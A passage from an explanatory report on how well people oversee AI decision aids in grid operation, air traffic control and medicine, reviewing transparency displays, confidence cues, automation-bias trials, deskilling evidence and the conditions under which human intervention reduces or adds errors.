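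Bessa's *AINETUS* reports that the project planned to bring its components together at the French grid operator RTE in April 2026 and to release more software in September 2026 and March 2027. One component is designed to predict when the AI is about to fail and warn the operator early. This could be valuable, but a trial would have to establish whether the warnings come in time and whether people respond to them. Until such results appear, the project's main evidence about real grid operators is the small GridOptions evaluation.

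### What the reliability rules leave to the company

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the bulk power system that grid companies must follow. One group of these, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, covers the security of important computer systems. These standards can apply to an AI tool in a control room as they would to other software there, but they do not cover whether the tool's advice is good.

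*AI in the Control Room*, a guide from the grid-operator training company HSI, points out that these standards were not written for AI that learns in use or changes often. Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* adds that AI does not change a company's basic obligations. If an operator follows bad AI advice and breaks a reliability rule, the company has still broken that rule. Both sources are commercial guides, not legal authorities, but their interpretation gives companies a good reason to test a tool before relying on it.

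HSI advises companies to decide for themselves who approves an AI model for use in operations, how to check its accuracy against the physics of the grid, and how to track updates.

In Europe, the AI Act might eventually add requirements, but it is still unclear whether a congestion adviser counts as high-risk. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a comprehensive risk assessment of GridOptions, including its compliance requirements, had not yet been done.

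Grid companies have one advantage over hospitals in checking AI advice, because the physics of power flow is well understood. An operator can use a conventional simulator, independent of the AI, to calculate whether a proposed switching plan would overload a line. This check works best a day ahead. Bessa notes that conventional tools can be too slow for real-time switching decisions, so operators may have to make the most urgent decisions without it.

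## Do explanations and confidence displays help people judge AI advice?

A grid operator who has no time to run a separate simulation has to judge a switching plan by what the AI tool itself displays. An air traffic controller deciding on a recommended turn is in the same position. A display can contain four kinds of information, which answer different questions:

| Information | Example for the recommended turn | Question it answers |
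|---|---|---|
| State and limits | Radar data 4 seconds old; no tests with thunderstorms in the sector | Is the tool working, and in conditions it can handle? |
| Reasons | A third aircraft below rules out a descent | Why this turn? |
| Confidence | 80 per cent | How likely is this recommendation to be right? |
| Track record | Right in 960 of the last 1,000 conflicts | How often is the tool right in general? |

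A system's track record is an average across its recommendations, so the controller cannot use it to decide which one to reject. A confidence figure applies to a single recommendation, but it helps only if it is accurate. For example, about 80 in 100 of the recommendations marked "80 per cent" should turn out to be right.

### Chen's transparency model

An influential model of what to display came from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. They worked out what an "agent", meaning a robot or program with some independence, should reveal to support each one:

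- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes, such as a 15-degree turn to keep two aircraft apart.
- Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considered, such as the traffic below.
- Level 3 is the outcome it projects and how uncertain that is, for example that the aircraft will pass 7 miles apart, give or take a mile.

Each of Endsley's levels of awareness builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They give a system's track record no level of its own, although they draw on an earlier proposal to show operators that history.

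The model is meant to calibrate people's reliance on an agent, not to increase their trust in it. If a display reveals that the agent is unreliable, Chen and colleagues expect people to trust it less. They also list a failure in which someone rightly rejects the advice but then makes a different mistake. A display that exposes an error does not necessarily help the operator find the right answer.

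### What experiments on the model found

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with an agent that helped people direct unmanned vehicles. The agent recommended two plans for each mission and was wrong in three of the eight missions. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the display expanded from the first level of information to all three. Their workload and response times did not rise.

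The agent was wrong when its plans did not reflect outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants had that information and could check the agent's reasons against it. An air traffic controller who has just heard a pilot ask to descend can do the same. A radiologist looking at the same scan as the software often has no extra information to check against, so explanations may help less in radiology.

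Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, review this study, whose participants were college students, along with others:

| Experiment | Effect of showing more | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the vehicle study, with uncertainty as a separate step | Best performance with everything on display, including uncertainty | Slower responses, but no more workload |
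| Robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad | Better answers to SAGAT-style questions about the robot's reasoning and future state; uncertainty added nothing | No more workload |
| Software that helps people classify targets | Better classification and more trust when the display included sensor accuracy and uncertainty | Slower decisions and more workload |

Adding detail to an explanation can also undo its benefits. In another experiment, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy. It gave some participants no reason, some a short reason such as dense fog ahead, and some the same reason with the age of the report. The short reason made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. Adding the age of the report cancelled these gains, perhaps because people were unsure what an hour-old fog report implied. A display that shows the age of data may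 therefore also need to show whether the data are still good enough for the decision.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, where participants also had information about the alternative route, the reasons harmed people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

Chen (2021) summed up this research in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* and found that transparency improved performance without significantly increasing workload. However, Chen warned that showing projected outcomes may lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much. Culture also affects how readily people accept advice. In a comparison of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, Taiwanese participants were more inclined to accept recommendations from an agent that revealed little about itself.

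### Why explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive

An explanation helps people judge advice only if it is less convincing when the advice is wrong. A language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. People may also be persuaded by the mere presence of evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which citations increased people's trust in AI answers even when the citations were random. People also defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education.

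An explanation can therefore raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice, so the proper measure is calibrated reliance, which requires counting accepted right advice and accepted wrong advice separately. In the following invented example, an adviser gives 900 right and 100 wrong recommendations. For simplicity, we assume that people who reject right advice always make a mistake and people who reject wrong advice always find the right answer.

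| Display (invented numbers) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 720 of 900 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 790 of 1,000 |
| Persuasive explanation | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 895 of 1,000 |
| Informative explanation | 810 of 900 (90%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 895 of 1,000 |

Both explanations improve decisions by the same amount, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no difference between them. But people given the persuasive explanation accept four times as many of the adviser's errors, which matters if the adviser gets worse. Suppose unfamiliar weather makes 300 of the 1,000 recommendations wrong, and people accept right and wrong advice each at the same rate as before. Those given the persuasive explanation would make 785 correct decisions, and those given the informative one would make 885.

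### Citations that appear to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues measured how often 46 dermatology physicians changed their answers for better or worse after seeing AI advice. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with CORA, a language-model assistant that cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. The doctors rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

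| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor ended up right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor stayed right | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors reasonably treated supportive citations as a sign that CORA was right. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 93 per cent of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 66 per cent otherwise. But supportive citations also misled the doctors when CORA was wrong. A passage can cover the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

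The 35 per cent figure is based on only 23 decisions. CORA always showed its citations, so we cannot tell from the study what the doctors would have done without them. Judging the citations favourably may have persuaded some doctors, but doctors who already found the answer convincing may also have judged the citations more generously. Still, these doctors had examined each cited passage, as the FDA hopes doctors will under its independent-review criterion, and many gave up a correct answer.

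### The traffic-light trial

A confidence rating from a source other than the adviser could avoid this problem, because the rater has no answer of its own to justify. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) tested such a rating in a randomised trial. An earlier trial with 44 physicians, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had found that wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate.

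The new trial included 72 physicians with training in the use of AI. Each assessed six written cases and could choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had introduced deliberately. The control group saw the recommendations alone, while the treatment group also saw two cues:

- a track record, in the form of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions
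- a confidence rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light, which averaged the ratings of three language models

According to the trial's registered plan, listed under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

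Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the registry entry on the website Syfrah (2026), physicians earned a point for each plausible diagnosis and each correct finding for or against it, and up to a point for each sensible next step. The most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one 9, so the score depends heavily on that one answer.

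The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *P* = 0.016). The cues probably helped, but the true gain could range from very small to substantial.

### What the trial cannot separate

Physicians in the treatment group always saw both cues, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because only it could distinguish a good recommendation from a bad one. But the accuracy figure may have made physicians more careful with every case. The control group saw no cue, and a reminder to check the advice might have produced some of the same benefit.

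The 7.6-point difference also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether physicians rejected more errors, accepted more good advice, or both. Measuring calibrated reliance requires separate results for each.

Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a red light was more likely to be justified than it would be with a good tool. As with sepsis alerts, a larger share of warnings are false when the problem is rarer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the light turns red for 70 per cent of wrong advice and 10 per cent of right advice. If half the advice is wrong, 88 per cent of red lights are justified. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, 7 per cent are, and doctors may learn to ignore the light.

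### If the raters share the adviser's error

A traffic light helps only if the raters detect the adviser's errors. The raters listed in the registered plan are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so at most two of the raters were independent of the adviser. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had introduced the errors and GPT-5.1 could detect a mistake that was not its own. In real use, it would have to detect its own mistakes.

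For example, suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 per cent. If GPT-5.1 rates its own wrong answer at 95 per cent and the other two models rate it at 50, the average is 65 and the light is red. If all three models make the same error and rate the answer at 95, the light is orange, as it would be for much good advice. If all three are certain of the wrong answer, the light is green.

Averaging works well when the raters make unrelated mistakes. If each independently misses 20 per cent of errors, all three will miss less than 1 per cent of them. But if all three have learned the same outdated guideline, they may miss every error that follows from it. The doctor would see what looks like independent support for bad advice, which could be worse than having no light. Using models from different developers reduces this risk, but checking the advice against the patient's test results or a current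 drug database would be more independent.

### Where explanations failed to help

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study from 2023 by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with advice from systematically biased AI models. The biased advice made them less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. AI has improved greatly since then, but the study tested people's ability to recognise bad advice, which better models do not necessarily improve.

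A 2026 experiment gives a more favourable result, though its cause is unclear. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats:

| Format of the advice | How often GPT-4 was right | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
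|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first on the list) | 80% (first on the list) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94 per cent) than when it was right (91 per cent), which would be surprising if they were checking the reasoning closely.

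Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, but this check excluded cases in which the format could have mattered most. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The format probably helps, though perhaps because radiologists become more likely to accept good advice rather than better at spotting bad advice.

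The list did worst, even though it seems to encourage doctors to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. This result weakens the case for the FDA's former preference for lists over single recommendations.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review from that year, found no direct test of whether fluent language makes automation bias worse, although the concern is plausible.

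*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles and argues that transparency is only a step towards oversight. One of those articles reports that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take control. If they have only 20 seconds, a better explanation does not help them.

### Comparing the user's opinion with the AI's

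A system can show where its answer differs from the user's, as well as explaining its own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports another 2026 trial, in which 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4 assessed the same written cases. The system then listed where its assessment and the physician's agreed and differed, and criticised each diagnosis.

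Physicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. When physicians went first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8 per cent. Each case took about 11 minutes.

When the AI agreed with the physician, it had not always reached its answer independently. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the physician went first and in 3 per cent when the AI went first. A system of this kind should generate its advice before it receives the user's opinion, even if it displays that advice afterwards.

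### Which displays have support

| Display | Where it has helped | Effect on wrong advice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, reasons and projected outcome | Simulated missions with unmanned vehicles | Better rejection when people had information the agent had not considered | No extra time in one study, slower responses in its repeat |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiology cases | Followed about as often as a bare diagnosis | Accuracy gain over no AI remained after adjustment for decision time |
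| Citations | Dermatology questions | Often accepted if a citation seemed supportive | About 2 minutes a question, including an unaided answer |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Written diagnostic cases | Probably helpful, but the overall score cannot confirm it | Planned session of about 12 minutes a case |
| Comparison of the user's opinion with the AI's | Written diagnostic cases | Some decisions got worse | About 11 minutes a case |

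When a controller has a few minutes or less to decide, the display with the strongest evidence behind it shows a proposed action, a short reason and a projected outcome. This is broadly consistent with EASA's advice to leave longer explanations until after a time-critical decision. The evidence comes from simulated military missions, so it needs to be confirmed with controllers. It is strongest where the operator has information that the tool lacks, such as a pilot's radio call.

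Comparing opinions or reading citations suits slower work, such as a difficult diagnosis or a grid plan for the next day. A traffic-light rating takes only a moment to read and could suit fast or slow work, if its raters don't depend on the same data and models as the adviser.

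## Can a human overseer catch the system's errors?

A confidence rating or a short explanation can point to an error, but a person still has to notice it, understand it and act in time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe what this requires and judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

One of their examples is automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor tracks the patient's glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself, even at night. At mealtimes it only recommends a dose, which the patient accepts or changes. Too much insulin can cause seizures or unconsciousness, and too little can lead to a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The overseer is usually the patient, so the conditions for good oversight have to hold in ordinary life:

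| Condition | What the patient needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Current glucose, its trend and the amount of insulin still active | Pressure on the sensor during sleep produces a falsely low reading |
| Time | A warning early enough to eat sugar or stop the pump | The patient sleeps through the alarm |
| Competence | The ability to compare readings with symptoms, meals and exercise | The person in charge is a carer with no medical training |
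| Authority | The power to change a dose or switch to manual control | A school does not let its staff change a child's dose |
| Motivation | The willingness to respond to every alert | Frequent false alarms have taught the patient to ignore them |

Unlike many control-room operators, the patient can check a doubtful sensor reading against an independent measurement, a finger-prick glucose test.

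The overseer can catch an error only if all five conditions hold at the same time. If each holds in 90 per cent of the cases in which the system is wrong, and they fail independently, all five hold in only 59 per cent of those cases (0.9⁵). The share of errors the overseer catches, *c*, then cannot exceed 59 per cent, even though no single condition looks weak.

The person on the spot cannot see some errors. A patient may not notice that glucose runs high after most dinners, but a clinician who reviews three months of data can see the pattern and change the settings. Likewise, an air traffic controller can reject one bad turn, while supervisors and engineers compare rejected turns across sectors to look for a common cause. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight, including one that checks compliance with the rules. The slower layers usually act too late to stop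 an error as it happens, but they can help prevent later ones.

The framework is a planning aid, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm. Its examples were filled in by the same people who developed it. Doing so did expose some gaps. For example, two overseers in a hiring process might each leave the checking to the other.

### Willingness to check

An overseer's motivation is easy to overlook. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), psychologists and computer scientists in four workshops oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Participants preferred to work out where the AI was weak and concentrate on those answers, or on borderline grades. Grading is not safety-critical, but a controller who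 must approve hundreds of turns has a similar problem.

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes experiments in which people who felt personally accountable were less likely to follow wrong advice or to miss problems the automation had missed. Merely following procedures did not offer the same protection. But accountability is fair only if the overseer can prevent the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that hold people responsible for failures they had no means to stop.

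A second overseer may help less than expected. Two people who each independently catch half of the errors would together catch 75 per cent. But Stein reports that teams in experiments did no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume that the other has checked.

People also misjudge how they will behave. In one set of cockpit simulations that Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying they would not. An operator's assurance that they would notice a bad recommendation is therefore weak evidence. Training that includes deliberate automation failures works better than training that only warns about them, but it does not remove the bias.

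Poor training can affect a whole organisation. In Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis named unwarranted trust in the system as a main cause and found that training had put too little emphasis on checking the system's classifications.

### Why rare errors get through

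If *e* is again the tool's error rate and a controller receives *N* recommendations a year, then

errors that reach an aircraft = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

The following invented figures assume 200 shifts a year with 40 recommendations in each:

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that are wrong (*e*) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong recommendations a year | 80 | 8 |
| Share of errors the controller catches (*c*) | 80% | 20% |
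| Errors that reach an aircraft | 16 | 6.4 |

The newer tool is safer even though the controller has become a much worse overseer, because it makes so few errors that a controller who caught none of them would let through only 8. If the tool were wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, the same decline in oversight would let 32 errors through, so a better tool makes up for weaker oversight only if it is much more accurate.

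As errors become rarer, *c* is likely to fall for several reasons. The controller sees a wrong recommendation every two or three shifts with the older tool but only every 25 shifts with the newer one, and each check in between seems a waste of time. Stein calls the result "learned carelessness". The controller also sees fewer examples of what an error looks like. And the remaining errors may be the subtle ones, because developers have already fixed those that were easy to find.

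Even a careful overseer will miss a larger share of a system's errors when those errors are rare. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer collects clues until there is enough evidence to intervene. If errors are rare, most recommendations that look odd are right, so it is sensible to demand stronger evidence before rejecting one. The overseer will then accept some wrong recommendations because the evidence against them is too weak.

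### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

Medicine has the most direct experiments on how people respond to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources.

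Half of the physicians received the original recommendations. The other half received a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

| Average score | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
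|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw difference is one group's average score minus the other's. The adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike apart from the advice they received. With only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can easily put stronger doctors in one of them. Suppose the physicians who received flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice. The raw gap of 11.6 points would then understate the harm, which would be 14.0 points.

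Both figures understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they average the three flawed cases with three sound ones. If the errors had no effect on the sound cases, the adjusted loss was about 28 points per flawed case, and the physicians still scored about 62 per cent for the leading diagnosis in those cases. So they did not always copy the AI. Some had not consulted it, and others presumably noticed that something was wrong.

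The trial had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. The 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues did include unaided diagnosis. According to Stein, biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy in that study by 11.3 percentage points, while accurate AI raised it by 2.9 to 4.4. The Pakistani trial also had no doctors without AI training, so it can't show whether the course helped, though the course clearly wasn't enough.

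*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer to measuring *c*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
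|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real product, and a tool that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would be unlikely to stay in use. With a better tool, the radiologists would have seen fewer errors and might have caught a smaller share of them.

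### Is the problem AI, or wrong information?

In a reply to the 44-physician trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor may also anchor on a colleague's mistaken note. No group in the trial received the same errors attributed to a person, so the trial shows that wrong advice from an AI does harm, but not whether it does more harm than wrong advice from a person.

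There is some evidence that human oversight could make decisions worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites research in which people were more likely to dismiss advice if they thought it came from a machine.

For a hospital deciding whether a tool is ready, though, the distinction matters less. An uncaught error harms the patient wherever it came from, and the hospital still needs to know how many errors its doctors catch. One AI system can also give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors, whereas a colleague's mistaken note reaches only a few. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If people are vulnerable to any confident source, warnings about AI in particular will do little, and it makes more sense to have doctors commit to a view before they see anyone else's. The traffic-light rating that the same team tested later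 is another possible remedy.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer used. A recent test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a tool after they had become used to it.

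Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the rate was 22.4 per cent. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means that about a fifth fewer patients had an adenoma detected. That would be a serious loss, because a higher detection rate lowers the risk of later bowel cancer.

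The study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so it does not establish that AI caused the fall. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of it. The study covered only a few months on either side of the change, and all the doctors were experienced. Trainees who have never worked without AI might do worse, or might learn from what it marks. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a later study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal" that endoscopists learn from working with AI over the long term.

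The evidence on skill loss in colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and it concerns doctors working without AI rather than overseeing it. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone will probably also find fewer of those the AI misses, but the Polish study did not measure this.

Skill loss is most dangerous where people rarely take over but must do it well. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the crew failed to recover the aircraft manually. Stein uses the accident to show how fragile skills can become when automation normally does the work, but cautions against blaming automation bias alone. Similarly, Stein argues that an office reviewing nuclear safety documents could keep processing applications at the usual speed after its staff had lost the ability to notice the AI's errors, and its output figures would not show the loss.

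### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Gaube and colleagues describe an ambitious form of oversight in which a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that this was not the usual result. Most of the AI in those studies predates today's language models. The same researchers have since combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), almost none of which were in the first analysis.

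Both analyses express differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.5 means the average person in one group did better than about 69 per cent of the other group.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

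AI improved people's performance in both analyses, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. As AI improves, more tasks will fall into the second group.

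In a well-known trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, yet access to it barely improved the physicians' scores. A later trial by Everett and colleagues, in which a customised system compared its opinion with the physician's, produced larger gains.

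These averages are weak evidence about any particular control room. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a test of the AI alone, and the results vary far more than chance would explain. The analysis counts speed, accuracy and creative quality all as performance. An average also gives a missed collision no more weight than any other mistake, although preventing rare disasters may be the whole purpose of the overseer. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

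The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher in a given experiment, and the combination is compared with that higher score. This could explain a small shortfall, but it could hardly explain one of half a standard deviation where the AI is clearly stronger.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) raise a more substantial objection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice. Only 10 papers had experiments in which any participants learned whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people cannot learn when to trust the AI.

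People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people received both explanations and feedback (*g* = 0.30), but worse when they received explanations without feedback (−0.31). The favourable figure comes from only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit, and none of the experiments varied feedback deliberately. It is still plausible that feedback helps, though it would suit some jobs better than others. An air traffic controller sees within minutes whether two aircraft have passed safely, but a radiologist may not find out for a year that a scan contained a tumour, and may never find out unless the hospital reports the outcome back.

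### When intervention makes things worse

Human oversight can add errors as well as remove them. Let *r* be the share of good recommendations that the overseer rejects in favour of something worse, and assume that the overseer corrects every error they catch. Then

wrong decisions = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*.

Without an overseer, the share of wrong decisions would simply be *e*. Oversight therefore reduces errors only if

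*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*.

For an overseer who catches half of the AI's errors, the limits are:

| AI's error rate | The overseer does more good than harm if they wrongly reject fewer than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 18 good recommendations |
| 1% | 1 in 198 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,998 |

Few people could meet the last of these standards over a working year. According to In-Mind, people override good advice because they feel a need to contribute something, particularly if they are legally responsible for the decision. They also underestimate the system's accuracy, even after seeing the statistics, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. In-Mind cites studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching in which people with AI did worse than the AI alone. In one, experienced radiologists were about 60 per cent accurate at detecting a lung cancer on CT scans, and the AI was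 80 per cent accurate.

Delay can do harm even when the overseer eventually agrees with the system. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers 4 nautical miles in 30 seconds, and the required separation between aircraft is only 5 nautical miles. This is why collision-avoidance advisories already take precedence over the controller's instructions.

Soeffker and Shyshova (2025) ask whether it is right to subordinate a more reliable decision-maker to a less reliable one. People usually have the final word for legal, moral and practical reasons, but this is not automatically the safer choice.

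The case against human intervention is strong when the system's reliability is well established, conditions are within the tested range, and time is short. It weakens quickly otherwise. An error rate of 0.1 per cent describes the tested cases, and the overseer may be there for a situation the test did not include. For example, a pilot who has just asked to descend may have given the controller information that the tool does not have. Errors also differ in severity. If the errors an overseer catches are on average 20 times as harmful as those the overseer introduces, the tolerable rate of wrong rejections is 20 times what it would be if both were equally harmful.

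In-Mind suggests that the AI handle cases in which it is confident and refer the others to a person, since removing people would limit performance to what the AI can do alone. In a related arrangement, the Swedish MASAI trial used a second radiologist only for the mammograms that the software scored as riskiest. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI did different parts of a task, but they caution that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

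Selective review would miss the system's confident errors, because they would never reach a person. A sensible precaution is to also send reviewers a random sample of the confident cases, which would give them routine practice to maintain their skills. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act seems to allow this, since it requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk system's output but does not say that they must approve every output.

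### The Minab school strike

Military targeting raises the same questions about oversight, but the best-known recent case remains unresolved. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so no published official finding shows whether AI contributed to the strike or whether anyone had a real chance to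 stop it.

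## How can readiness be tested before use and checked afterwards?

Investigators of the Minab strike have to establish whether anyone had a real chance to stop it. Developers can examine the same question before a system goes into use by testing the system with the people who will oversee it. The human readiness level scale is one way to track the progress of that work.

### Human readiness levels

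Engineers have long rated new technology on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA created in the 1970s. A tool can climb that scale without anyone checking whether people can use it safely. In 2021, human-factors specialists published a parallel scale for human use as the American standard ANSI/HFES 400. The two scales match level by level:

| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
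|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Basic facts about the relevant human abilities and limits |
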